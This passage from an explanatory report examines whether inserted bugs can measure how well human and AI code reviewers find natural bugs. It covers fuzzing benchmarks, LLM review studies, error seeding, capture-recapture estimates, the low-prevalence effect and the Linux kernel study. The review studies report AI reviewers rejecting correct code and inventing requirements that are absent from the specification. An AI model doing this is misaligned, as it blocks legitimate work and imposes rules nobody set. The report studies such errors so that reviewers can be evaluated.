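The fuzzers found most of the inserted bugs, and three of them found the majority of the LAVA-M bugs within two hours. Much of this success depended on giving the fuzzer a list of the constants in the compiled program, which include LAVA's magic values. In one-day runs, AFL found 15 of 861 inserted bugs without the list and 655 with it.

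Newer versions of LAVA try to block this trick by requiring three input values to satisfy an equation, such as *xy* − *z* = *C*. Some fuzzers got around this too, because when *x* is 1 and *z* is 0, the equation becomes *y* = *C* and the fuzzer again has to find only one magic value. Even in the harder group of Rode0day programs, the median time to find a bug was about three hours.

The same programs contained at least 50 publicly reported natural bugs, and no fuzzer found any of them, but the comparison was unfair to the fuzzers in two ways. First, most of the natural bugs corrupt memory without crashing the program, so a fuzzer detects them only with an extra tool that turns such errors into crashes. The researchers left that tool out because LAVA's bugs cause crashes without it. Second, the 17 natural bugs with known triggering inputs in tcpdump, a network analyser, needed different command-line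 options from the ones in the experiment, so no input could have triggered them.

The researchers therefore looked at how close the fuzzers had come to the bugs. They ran the known triggering inputs for 35 of the natural bugs and recorded which blocks of code each input used. In the database SQLite, no fuzzer had reached 34% of those blocks. In `file`, the utility that LAVA's designers had used, the fuzzers had reached all but 13 of 1,831 blocks. Two of the four natural bugs in `file` would have crashed the program without the extra tool, so the fuzzers could have detected those two, but they missed them. In a later experiment, improved versions of two fuzzers occasionally found three of the four.

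Bundt and colleagues also counted the jumps between each bug and the program's "main path", the code that fuzzers typically reach within an hour. In the three programs with known natural bugs, 172 of the 204 inserted bugs were at most one jump from the main path. The two natural bugs in `file` were at least two functions beyond it. The inserted bugs were close to it because LAVA can insert a bug only in code that runs on its sample input. New code gets steeply harder to reach, so a bug a few functions away can take a fuzzer far longer to find.

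The natural bugs were also the ones that remained after Google's OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing `file` for years, and the program's developers had presumably fixed the easy ones by then. The experiment compared these remaining bugs with newly inserted ones, so it doesn't show that natural bugs are harder to find when a programmer first writes them.

A code reviewer can read a line without constructing an input that reaches it, so a bug's distance from the main execution path matters little in a review. The distance between the faulty line and the information that shows it is wrong probably matters more, and the insertion method also determines that distance. The information may be in the same line, in another file, or not in any code at all.

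### Detectors that learned from inserted bugs

Before large language models, researchers trained smaller models to detect particular kinds of bug, such as variable misuse (writing `total += prices[n]` where the programmer meant `prices[i]`). Natural examples were scarce, so the researchers trained the models on correct functions and on copies with inserted bugs.

He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, showed that results on inserted bugs could carry over badly to natural ones. Their detector for variable misuse was nearly perfect on a test set made in the same way as its training data. When they replaced the inserted bugs with natural ones from GitHub, precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%. When they also added a large amount of correct code to imitate real projects, precision dropped to 3%. That last drop only reflects the larger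 share of correct code, so the fall in recall is the evidence about the bugs themselves.

That fall reflects both the difficulty of natural bugs and the detector's training, which used only inserted bugs. *DeepMutants* (2021) had already found that such detectors do best on the kind of mutant they trained on. A reviewer without that training might show a smaller gap.

He et al. improved their detector by training it first on inserted bugs and then on a few hundred natural bugs among a realistic amount of correct code. The table shows the results on natural bugs for two kinds of mistake. One is a wrong operator, such as `<` in place of `<=`.

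| Training | Variable misuse: precision | Variable misuse: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Natural bugs only | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Inserted, then natural | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

When trained on natural bugs alone, the variable-misuse detector learned to label all code as correct. The inserted bugs were therefore useful for training, though they were a poor test. *Can we learn from developer mistakes?* (Richter, 2022) similarly reported that training on mutants and then on real fixes nearly doubled an existing model's success at locating natural bugs.

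Language models can review code without special training on inserted bugs, but in some recent tests they still did much better on inserted bugs than on real pull requests. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five models on 100 small changes with bugs inserted by rules and on 50 pull requests from well-known open-source projects. They scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number from 0 to 1. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on the inserted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests.

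Very little of that difference can safely be attributed to whether the bugs were inserted or natural. The changes with inserted bugs had a median length of 5 lines, and the real pull requests had a median of 117. No change with an inserted bug was longer than 40 lines and no real pull request was shorter than 20, so the effects of size and origin are almost impossible to separate in this data. The real pull requests were bug fixes, and a program marked the lines that each fix removed or changed as the location of the bug. Fixes often include unrelated tidying, which the scorer would have counted as bugs that the reviewer missed. One of the researchers works for a company that sells a review tool, and the models used that tool's prompt.

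### Natural bugs and mutants in the same hardware designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) avoids most of these problems by comparing inserted and natural bugs in the same designs. The code is in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each of the 114 matched pairs has a specification, a correct module and a faulty one. In 97 of the pairs, the faulty module is a language model's failed attempt at the task, so the bug is natural. Engineers inserted the bugs in the other 17 by hand. A simulator confirmed that each correct module passed its tests and each faulty one failed.

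Twelve models from four companies each received the specification and a single module. They had to answer "correct" or "buggy", or abstain, without running any code. The table shows the mistakes of six of them.

| Model | Faulty modules accepted (of 114) | Correct modules rejected (of 114) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 33 |
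| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 47 |

Across all twelve models, reviewers rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. They often misapplied a Verilog rule or objected to legal features of the language. Some also invented requirements that weren't in the specification, such as how the circuit should reset.

For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a mutant of the same correct module, made by changing a single operator or value. The twelve models missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 judgments and the mutant in 9 of 504. Recall was only 3.8 percentage points lower on natural bugs (94.4% versus 98.2%), but the models were about three times as likely to miss them. They rejected the correct modules about equally often in both conditions (22% and 21%).

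Mahmud reports *p* < 0.001 for the difference in misses, but the test treats the 504 judgments as independent, although they come from twelve models judging the same 42 bugs. Excluding one weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, reduces the misses from 28 to 19 for natural bugs and from 9 to 5 for mutants. Ten of the twelve models missed more natural bugs than mutants, one missed the same number of each, and one missed one more mutant than natural bugs. The evidence that models miss natural bugs more often is therefore fairly convincing, but the size of the gap is uncertain. After correction for the number of comparisons, no single model's accuracy differed significantly between the two conditions.

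On the full set of 50 mutants, the models missed 10 in 600 judgments, and 6 of those misses were on mutants that swap the two outcomes of a conditional expression. No model missed a mutant with a swapped logical operator. A collection with more conditional swaps would have shown a smaller gap.

The test oracle almost produced a much bigger, false gap. Mahmud started with 120 pairs and inspected the faulty modules that had barely failed their tests. In six pairs, the "faulty" module behaved exactly like the correct one and failed only because of how the simulator handles delays or the first moment of a run. Reviewers were right to accept these modules, but the benchmark scored each acceptance as a missed bug. These six pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 misses on the original set. Because of three of them, most models appeared to miss 30–50% of one code generator's bugs. After Mahmud removed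 those three, nine of the twelve models missed none of that generator's bugs. Such pairs make a test look harder than it is, as equivalent mutants do, but these were in the set of natural bugs.

The models also sometimes called a faulty module buggy without identifying the defect. Mahmud had two language models check the explanations for all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts on the 114 pairs. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked each explanation that the models labelled false. About 94% of the explanations named the real defect, and the rest were vague or blamed something that wasn't wrong. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 flagged a module with a faulty reset but objected to a legal piece of syntax and never mentioned the reset. Llama called 74% of the faulty modules buggy and explained only 41% of them correctly. The check didn't cover the mutants, so the comparison of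 28 and 9 misses is based on verdicts alone.

A reviewer's readiness to object can also hide differences in difficulty, because a reviewer that rejects almost everything would catch nearly all natural bugs and nearly all mutants. GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of the correct modules, so it had a good chance of rejecting a buggy module without finding the bug. When Mahmud told it to trace the logic and write its reasons before the verdict, it rejected only 19.3% of the correct modules, but its miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

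### When inserted bugs are the harder ones

*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg et al., 2025) found a gap in the other direction. The study asked 14 language models to repair 15 natural vulnerabilities in Java programs and 41 artificial ones derived from them. Another language model generated the artificial ones, and the study kept only the roughly 4% of candidates that failed the same tests with the same error messages as the natural vulnerability.

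Eight of the 15 natural vulnerabilities (53%) were repaired by at least one of the 14 models, compared with 10 of the 41 artificial ones (24%). Each model had a lower success rate on the artificial set. However, ten of the artificial vulnerabilities were variants of one natural vulnerability and seven were variants of another, and no model repaired any of these 17. They make up more than half of the 31 artificial vulnerabilities that no model repaired, so the comparison rests on closer to 15 cases than 41.

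One of the pairs suggests why the artificial versions might be harder. The natural flaw let an attacker reach forbidden directories because the program didn't check a web address for the characters `..`. The fix added a check on the variable `newRelativeUrl`, which holds the finished address. The artificial version applies that check to the variable `name` instead, which makes it useless. The code therefore appears to have the safeguard that the natural version lacks.

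The models were also older, such as GPT-4o, and were told that every function contained a vulnerability. The study tested repair, not detection, but it is some evidence that a one-word change can be harder to repair than the original mistake.

*SWE-at-Scale* also found inserted bugs harder to repair than natural ones. In every comparison it reports, models fixed fewer of its generated bugs on the first attempt than of the natural issues in SWE-bench Verified. But Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 repaired a far larger share of the bugs people had inserted than of the accidental mistakes two language models had made. How a bug is made seems to matter more than whether it was made on purpose.

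### Why the gap can go either way

An inserted bug may be easy to find simply because the edit left a visible trace. LAVA's `lava_get` calls are an extreme example. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), which used a language model to insert vulnerabilities into code from GitHub, warns that a sudden change of style could reveal an insertion. The risk is greater for larger edits, since a change as small as a flipped comparison shows no particular style.

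But a mutant changes only one token in otherwise correct code, so the surrounding code still reflects what the programmer meant and can reveal the bug. If a variable is called `maximum` and the loop keeps the smaller of two values, the name alone exposes the mistake. Mahmud suggests this as a likely reason why the hardware reviewers missed so few mutants. By contrast, a model that misunderstands its task writes a whole module around the misunderstanding, so the names, comments and surrounding logic all agree with the bug.

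A small set of experiments by Zietsman (2026) shows how much depends on such clues. The first five bugs were textbook errors, such as an off-by-one error, each in its own Python function. Claude reviewed each function five times without a specification and found the bug every time. The next five bugs were wrong only by a convention of a particular field. For example, one function estimated an interest rate between two known points by drawing a straight line between them, but bond traders conventionally use logarithms. Claude found three of these bugs in every run and another in four of five runs, but never found the interest-rate bug. In all five reviews of that function, Claude raised a concern about sorting and said the calculation was correct.

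In a third experiment, four AI reviewers looked at five more bugs of this kind, again five times each:

| Bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserve | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the day in gas trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit of a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

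The fuel function swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. In all five runs, Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule and approved the code. Small clues also changed the results. In the second experiment, Zietsman had to rewrite the functions' descriptions because they stated the conventions, which let the reviewer check the code against them. In the third, Amazon Q caught the gas-trading bug in all five runs until Zietsman removed an unused import that hinted at it.

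These results can't be used to estimate a general detection rate, because each experiment had only five functions and the bugs were chosen to support a hypothesis. But detection of these inserted bugs still ranged from 0% to 100%, a range that wouldn't have appeared in a test full of textbook mistakes. Natural bugs in company code often break rules that exist only inside the company, which reviewers can't infer from the code alone.

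Memory can distort results in either direction. If a model remembers the original version of a public program, an altered line may stand out, which would make inserted bugs easier to find and could explain part of Mahmud's gap. The correct modules for 97 of the 114 pairs come from a public benchmark that may be in the models' training data. A model that remembers a module would find the bug more easily in a one-token change than in a complete rewrite. Models scored higher on those 97 pairs than on the 17 newer ones, although the newer designs were also larger.

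A model may remember the fix for a natural bug. *BenchChecker* (2026) tries to identify benchmark bugs whose fixes a model probably saw in training. GPT-4o repaired 16 of 128 bugs (12.5%) in one benchmark, but only 5 of the 71 (7.0%) that remained after removing the suspect ones. Claude 3.5's rate fell from 26 of 128 (20.3%) to 8 of 59 (13.6%). GPT-4o's rate also fell among medium-difficulty bugs alone, from 10 of 65 to 2 of 31, so the remaining bugs weren't simply harder. The numbers are small, and both models date from 2024.

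*ASAD* (2026) cites research finding that the Java collection Defects4J carries the highest risk of memorisation among established benchmarks, though newer models with larger training budgets seemed to have memorised much less of it word for word. *ASAD* also argues that its models can't have relied on memory because they repaired at most 32.5% of the bugs, but that doesn't rule out that they remembered some of the fixes.

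Inserted bugs can also be harder to find than natural ones, mainly because experimenters can discard the easy ones. OpenAI's contractors, for example, replaced bugs that an AI critic always caught. Nobody screens natural bugs this way before review, so selection makes the test harder, by an amount the experimenter controls.

### Natural bugs are a selected sample too

Comparisons between inserted and natural bugs treat the natural ones as the standard, but every collection of natural bugs contains only those that someone found. Suppose a project has 60 easy natural bugs and 40 hard ones, and people eventually discover 50 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones. A new reviewer who catches 90% of easy bugs and 30% of hard ones would, on average, catch 80% of the discovered bugs but only 66% of all the natural bugs.

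| | Easy bugs | Hard bugs | Caught by the new reviewer | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the collection | 50 | 10 | 45 + 3 | 80% |
| Bugs nobody found | 10 | 30 | 9 + 9 | 45% |
| All bugs | 60 | 40 | 54 + 12 | 66% |

A test on the collection would measure the reviewer's recall as 80%, but the reviewer catches only 66% of the bugs. A set of inserted bugs that gave 66% would look too hard by comparison, even though it would be the more accurate test.

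How people found the bugs also matters. Bundt and colleagues warn that testing fuzzers on known bugs may favour small improvements to whatever method discovered those bugs. Similarly, a collection built from human review comments favours an AI reviewer that notices what human reviewers notice. Yang and colleagues collected harder bugs that people had missed before merging, but even those were eventually found.

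*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) illustrates the limit for security. Its eight agents caught between 32.5% and 78.1% of the known vulnerabilities in 265 code changes. All of them had been publicly disclosed and came from nine widely used projects, which attract far more security researchers than ordinary software does. The agents couldn't see the fixes, the project history or the web during the review, but the disclosures may have been in their training data.

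Using only recent code would reduce the risk that a model remembers the answer, but it would make the selection bias worse. People have had only a few months to discover bugs in a recent change, so the natural bugs collected from recent code will mostly be ones that cause trouble quickly.

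## Can inserted bugs show how many real bugs reviewers miss at work?

Collections of natural bugs leave out the ones nobody found, which are the ones a team would most like to count before releasing a program. Error seeding, which Harlan Mills used in 1972, estimates their number from the share of inserted bugs that reviewers find. The calculation is simple, but it works only if reviewers find natural bugs as often as inserted ones, and the result applies to everyday review only if people read as carefully at work as they do in a test.

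### Mills's estimate

Suppose someone inserts 50 bugs into a program. Reviewers find 40 of them, or 80%, and also report 20 natural bugs. If they find natural bugs at the same rate, those 20 are 80% of the natural bugs, so the program had 25 and the reviewers missed 5. Written out, the assumption is

natural bugs found ÷ natural bugs in total = inserted bugs found ÷ bugs inserted,

and rearranging it gives Mills's estimate:

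natural bugs in total = natural bugs found × bugs inserted ÷ inserted bugs found.

If reviewers find 40 of 50 inserted bugs and 20 natural ones, the estimated total of natural bugs is 20 × 50 ÷ 40 = 25, so they missed about 5. This assumes that both kinds of bug are equally easy to find. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites a 1984 objection by Musa and colleagues that inserted bugs are much easier to find. If reviewers find natural bugs only half as often as inserted ones, they find 40% of them, so the same 20 bugs imply a total of 50, of which the reviewers missed 30.

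| Reviewers find natural bugs | Recall on natural bugs | Natural bugs in total | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as often as inserted ones | 100% | 20 | 0 |
| equally often | 80% | 25 | 5 |
| three-quarters as often | 60% | 33 | 13 |
| half as often | 40% | 50 | 30 |
| a quarter as often | 20% | 100 | 80 |

The reviews are identical in every row, with 40 inserted bugs and 20 natural ones found, so we can't tell from them which row is right. When recall is high, even a small difference in difficulty between inserted and natural bugs can also change the estimate of missed bugs a lot. Mahmud's hardware reviewers caught 98.2% of mutants and 94.4% of natural bugs. If they had found 100 natural bugs, Mills's formula would estimate that they missed about 2, while their actual rate of 94.4% implies about 6.

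Bugs that turn up later can rule out some of the rows. Suppose users report 12 more natural bugs after the release, all of which were in the code the reviewers read. The program then had at least 32 natural bugs, so the reviewers found at most 62.5% of them, and the estimate of 25 was too low. The true total may be higher still, since users may not have run into every bug.

Chance and false alarms are smaller sources of error. Finding 40 of 50 inserted bugs is compatible with a true recall of 66% to 90%, which would put the total between 22 and 30 even if both kinds of bug were equally hard to find. Someone also has to check that the 20 natural bugs are real, because if 4 of them are false alarms, the estimate falls from 25 to 20.

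### Capture-recapture

Biologists have a similar way to count animals they can't see all at once. They catch some deer, mark them, release them and later catch a second group. If a quarter of the second group have marks, the biologists conclude that they marked about a quarter of all the deer.

Briand and colleagues describe Mills's method as the first use of this idea in software engineering. The inserted bugs correspond to the marked animals. In the example above, there are 50 inserted bugs, and the reviewers catch 60 bugs, 40 of them inserted. The estimated total is 50 × 60 ÷ 40 = 75 bugs, 50 inserted and 25 natural.

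In 1973 Basin proposed a version that needs no inserted bugs. Two testers search the same program separately, and whatever the first tester finds counts as marked. Suppose reviewer E finds 30 natural bugs, reviewer F finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. F found 18 of E's 30 bugs, or 60%. If F finds 60% of all the bugs, then F's 24 bugs imply a total of 40:

total = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40.

Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different bugs, so about 4 remain.

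This method avoids the question of whether inserted bugs resemble natural ones, but it underestimates the total if some bugs are hard for everyone to find. Suppose the program also has 40 subtle bugs that neither reviewer could notice. The reviewers would still find 30 and 24 bugs, with 18 in common, and the estimate would still be 40. The true total would be 80, and 44 bugs would remain instead of 4. The estimate is still too low in less extreme cases, because both reviewers tend to find the same easy bugs, which makes them look more thorough than they are.

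Reviewers who specialise cause the opposite error. If E looks mainly for security flaws and F for calculation mistakes, they might find only 6 of the same bugs, and the formula would give 120.

In ordinary code review, the second reviewer can usually read the first one's comments and has little reason to repeat them. This mostly determines how much their comments overlap, so an experimenter would have to hide each reviewer's comments from the other. Running the same AI reviewer twice doesn't give two independent lists either, because both runs will tend to miss the same bugs. If two runs find 30 bugs each and share 28, the estimated total is about 32, however many bugs the model can't detect.

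### Estimates from software inspections

In the early 1990s, Eick and colleagues used capture-recapture to estimate the number of defects in software design documents. Several inspectors read the same document separately before meeting to discuss it, and the estimate came from the overlap between their lists of defects. Nobody knew the true number, so the researchers asked the inspectors, who found the estimates plausible. This is weak support, because inspectors can't judge how many defects they all missed.

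Briand and colleagues used data from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where software professionals each read a requirements document alone. The documents contained 15 to 29 known defects. These were natural defects from the original writing of the documents or from later stages of development, and the experimenters had put them back. Two people merged the inspectors' lists of defects, because inspectors sometimes described the same defect differently or found it in different places.

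Six to eight inspectors had read each document. The researchers formed every possible team of two to six inspectors, used six formulas to estimate the number of defects from each team's lists, and compared the estimates with the true number. Some formulas allow for differences in inspectors' ability, some for differences in how hard defects are to find, and one for both.

The estimates were generally too low. Briand and colleagues wanted a typical error within 20% and no extreme outliers, and no formula met this standard with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the formula they considered best typically gave estimates 27% too low. Other formulas came closer on average but occasionally gave estimates far too high, including one from a team of three that was 15 times the true number. Estimates were also worse for documents with six defects than for documents with twelve.

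They recommended using at least four inspectors and a formula called the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. The simplest form of the formula takes the number of different bugs found and adds a share of the bugs that exactly one reviewer found, because when there are many of those, there are probably more that nobody found. With *k* reviewers, the share is (*k* − 1)/*k*. Reviewers E and F found 36 different bugs, 18 of which were on only one list, so the estimate rises from 40 to 36 + 18 × 1/2 = 45. That would still be far below the true total of 80 if the program had 40 bugs that neither reviewer could notice.

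*Evaluation of capture recapture models* tested the formulas on requirements documents that students had written for a course project, which contained the students' own mistakes. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second, but they were still useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again. Asking inspectors to guess may work as well for that purpose. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, and the median error was zero, though individual guesses could still have been far too high or too low.

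These estimates are harder to make in code review. Few pull requests get four separate reviewers, and most contain too few bugs for the reviewers' lists to overlap. If two reviewers find one bug each and the bugs are different, the basic formula divides by zero. A team can pool the results of hundreds of pull requests, but then it mixes easy bugs with hard ones, which pushes the estimate down.

### What happens when bugs are rare

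Even a perfect estimate of recall in a test may not apply to everyday review. Several of the benchmarks for AI reviewers have a bug in every pull request, and participants in experiments usually know what the researchers are looking for. OpenAI's contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each short piece of code, and few colleagues would spend that long at work.

Most of the evidence on how rarity affects detection comes from psychology. In an influential experiment that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people looked for tools among other everyday objects in noisy, see-through images that imitated baggage X-rays. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

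Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. They separated two possible causes of a miss, sensitivity (how well the searcher can tell a target from a harmless item) and criterion (how much evidence the searcher wants before reporting a target).

For example, suppose a reviewer gives each change a suspicion score. Clean changes average 0 and faulty ones average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A reviewer who flags every change scoring above 1 catches 84% of the faulty changes and wrongly flags 16% of the clean ones. If the same reviewer flags only changes scoring above 2, the figures fall to 50% and 2%. The reviewer can tell good code from bad equally well in both cases but misses about three times as many bugs in the second.

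Caruso and colleagues found that when targets were rare, searchers became much less willing to report one, a criterion shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated that figure. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people mostly learn from this feedback that there was nothing to find. Code reviewers seldom learn straight away whether a change they approved had bugs, so the laboratory results may exaggerate the effect on them.

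Some of the extra misses may be sensible. Suppose a warning sign appears in 60% of faulty changes and 5% of clean ones. In a test where half the changes are faulty, a change with the sign has a 92% chance of being faulty. In a company where 5% of changes are faulty, the chance is 39%. Under OpenAI's formula for when a comment is worth making, a bug that would take 15 minutes to deal with later is worth reporting only if the comment has more than a 60% chance of being right. A reviewer who follows that rule would comment on the change in the test but not at work.

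How rare each kind of bug is may matter, as well as how rare bugs are overall. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-search game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items were different objects from the common ones, so some may also have been harder to recognise. But the result suggests that a reviewer who often sees missing null checks could still overlook a kind of bug that comes up once a year.

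All of these experiments used pictures, letters or shapes rather than code, and there are good reasons not to apply a fourfold increase in misses to code review. A baggage screener gives a quick yes or no, while a code reviewer writes comments, can return to a change before it is merged, and usually finds something to discuss even when there is no bug. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people often missed rare targets because they had got used to answering "no" and responded too quickly. When they could correct their last answer, they caught many of their mistakes. However, Caruso and colleagues found a similar shift among professionals and novices and across most kinds of image, and a reviewer reading a tenth routine change in a row could plausibly also come to expect no bugs.

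Unlike a person, an AI reviewer that starts each review in a fresh session can't learn from its earlier reviews that bugs are rare. Its expectations come from its training and instructions, and the results of *Fixed or Deleted?* suggest that models take a mention of problems as a sign that problems exist. An AI reviewer's recall can therefore differ between a test and daily work mainly because the test used a different prompt.

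### Threat image projection and its side effects

Airports already insert false targets into real work through threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was false. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, explain that many countries require the system and that it monitors each screener's performance. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training. The detailed results are secret, but research on the system found that threat detection rose in airports that adopted it.

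This is Weinberg's bebugging applied to baggage screening. If inserted targets make people more alert, inserting bugs to measure code reviewers would also change how well they review.

Becker and colleagues tested how far the benefit extends. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among rotated Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with known answers, each followed by feedback, made the students better at finding the T in the ordinary trials. In a later eye-tracking experiment with 32 people, inserted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%, and false alarms stayed rare.

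The benefit was mostly limited to targets like the inserted ones. When people searched for both T and O and all the inserted targets were Ts, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. The researchers swapped the letters for other participants. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at items that resembled the target they had seen most often.

If code reviewers react in the same way, a company that inserts only off-by-one errors will train its staff to look for those errors. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of all bugs at first, and after a few months they catch 80% of the inserted kind but still 60% of natural bugs. If the code has 100 natural bugs, the reviewers find 60, and Mills's formula gives 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75 in total, with 15 missed, when they actually missed 40. Inserting many kinds of bug, each one rarely, should reduce this distortion.

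Inserted targets don't always help either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that breast screening with inserted targets did not detect more cancers than having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve detection of rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms.

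### The Linux kernel study

Inserting bugs into real work without permission can do lasting damage, as a study at the University of Minnesota showed. In August 2020, researchers there sent developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, a few patches with deliberate bugs. They wanted to see whether review would stop the patches, and they did not tell the developers about the test.

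A leading security conference accepted the resulting paper. According to the conference's statement, IEEE S&P (2021), all four reviewers recommended acceptance, and the committee did not discuss a member's brief remark about ethics. After people objected to the abstract, which the researchers published in November 2020, the conference asked them to consult the university's ethics board. The board decided that the study was not research on human subjects, but the committee later found that the board had received too little detail about the experiment.

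The affair became widely known in April 2021, when the same group sent the kernel developers more patches from a separate project. The university later said that the group had submitted these in good faith, although they were of poor quality. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel, banned the whole university from contributing. On 21 April, *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (Heimdahl and Terveen, 2021) announced that the computer science department had suspended the research and would investigate. Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List* reports that the researchers apologised a few days later for what they called a breach of shared trust. They withdrew the paper before the conference committee could vote on retracting it.

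The committee concluded that the study violated established guidelines for research on computer systems. It criticised the lack of consent, the failure to inform the developers afterwards and the risk of putting bugs into critical software. It thought a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project would have produced results at least as good with far less risk of harm.

The study didn't measure recall well either. IEEE S&P counted three buggy patches. The developers rejected all three, but possibly for reasons unrelated to the bugs. A rejection is evidence that a reviewer caught the bug only if the reviewer named it. Even if reviewers had named all three bugs, three would be far too few to estimate a catch rate.

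The accounts differ on whether the study's one valid patch went into the kernel. University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) lists four patches, including the valid one, and says that all four were stopped before they got past review. IEEE S&P says that the valid patch went into the kernel. Both agree that none of the buggy patches went in, as does TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*, which reports the findings of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board.

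The developers still had a lot of work, because they no longer trusted anything the university had sent. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the board re-reviewed 435 contributions associated with the university and found that 349 were correct and 39 needed fixing. Most of the others had already been fixed or no longer mattered. The university says that only the study's own patches were deliberately flawed, so the 39 were ordinary mistakes. The board recommended that the university find an experienced developer to check its patches before sending them.

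The rules are now stricter. Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* requires researchers who study developers' behavior to get their explicit agreement and fully inform them about the research. Anyone may still study public code and messages. The conference set up a committee to review the ethics of submitted papers, including those a university's ethics board has already approved.

### Testing live review with permission

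Some readers of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) compared the kernel study to the fake phishing emails companies send their employees. Others replied that management authorises those emails and that employees accept security monitoring as a condition of their work. Neither was true of the kernel developers. A company can get management's permission to insert bugs into its own reviews, although it would do well to ask the reviewers too.

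The company can tell reviewers that some changes over the next year will contain an inserted bug, without revealing which ones, and let anyone who objects opt out. The announcement may make reviewers read more carefully, but the company can check for this by comparing review times and comment counts before and after it. Developers also need to agree to have bugs inserted in their changes. Otherwise, they may spend an afternoon puzzling over a mistake they didn't make, or get blamed for it.

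Removing an inserted bug matters most when the reviewer misses it, because the reviewer has then approved a change that contains it. The safest arrangement copies threat image projection, which adds a gun to the picture of a bag without putting one in the bag. The review page shows a copy of the change with the bug inserted, and the real branch never contains it. When the reviewer submits the review, the system reveals the bug, shows the original lines and prompts the reviewer to check them. If the bug has to go into the real branch, the system should block merging and prevent anyone else from building on that branch until someone removes the bug.

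The company also has to insert few enough bugs that faulty changes stay rare. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 changes every three months, and 50 of them contain natural bugs. Inserting bugs into 20 of the clean changes raises the share of faulty ones from 5% to 7%, which reviewers probably wouldn't notice. But 20 bugs give only a rough estimate of recall, and the team would need a year to insert 80 at that rate. Inserting 200 in three months would give a precise estimate, but a quarter of the changes would be faulty.

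AI reviewers are much easier to test. The company can copy a pull request, insert a bug, run the reviewer on the copy with its usual instructions and then delete the copy. Developers never see the altered code, and the reviewer can't tell the copy from ordinary work if the edit is well hidden. This measures what the AI reviewer misses on its own, but bugs reach users only when human reviewers miss them too. If the AI misses 20% of bugs and people miss 50%, both miss 10% if their misses are unrelated, but as many as 20% if people miss every bug the AI misses. To find the true figure, the company would have to give the same inserted bugs to people as well.
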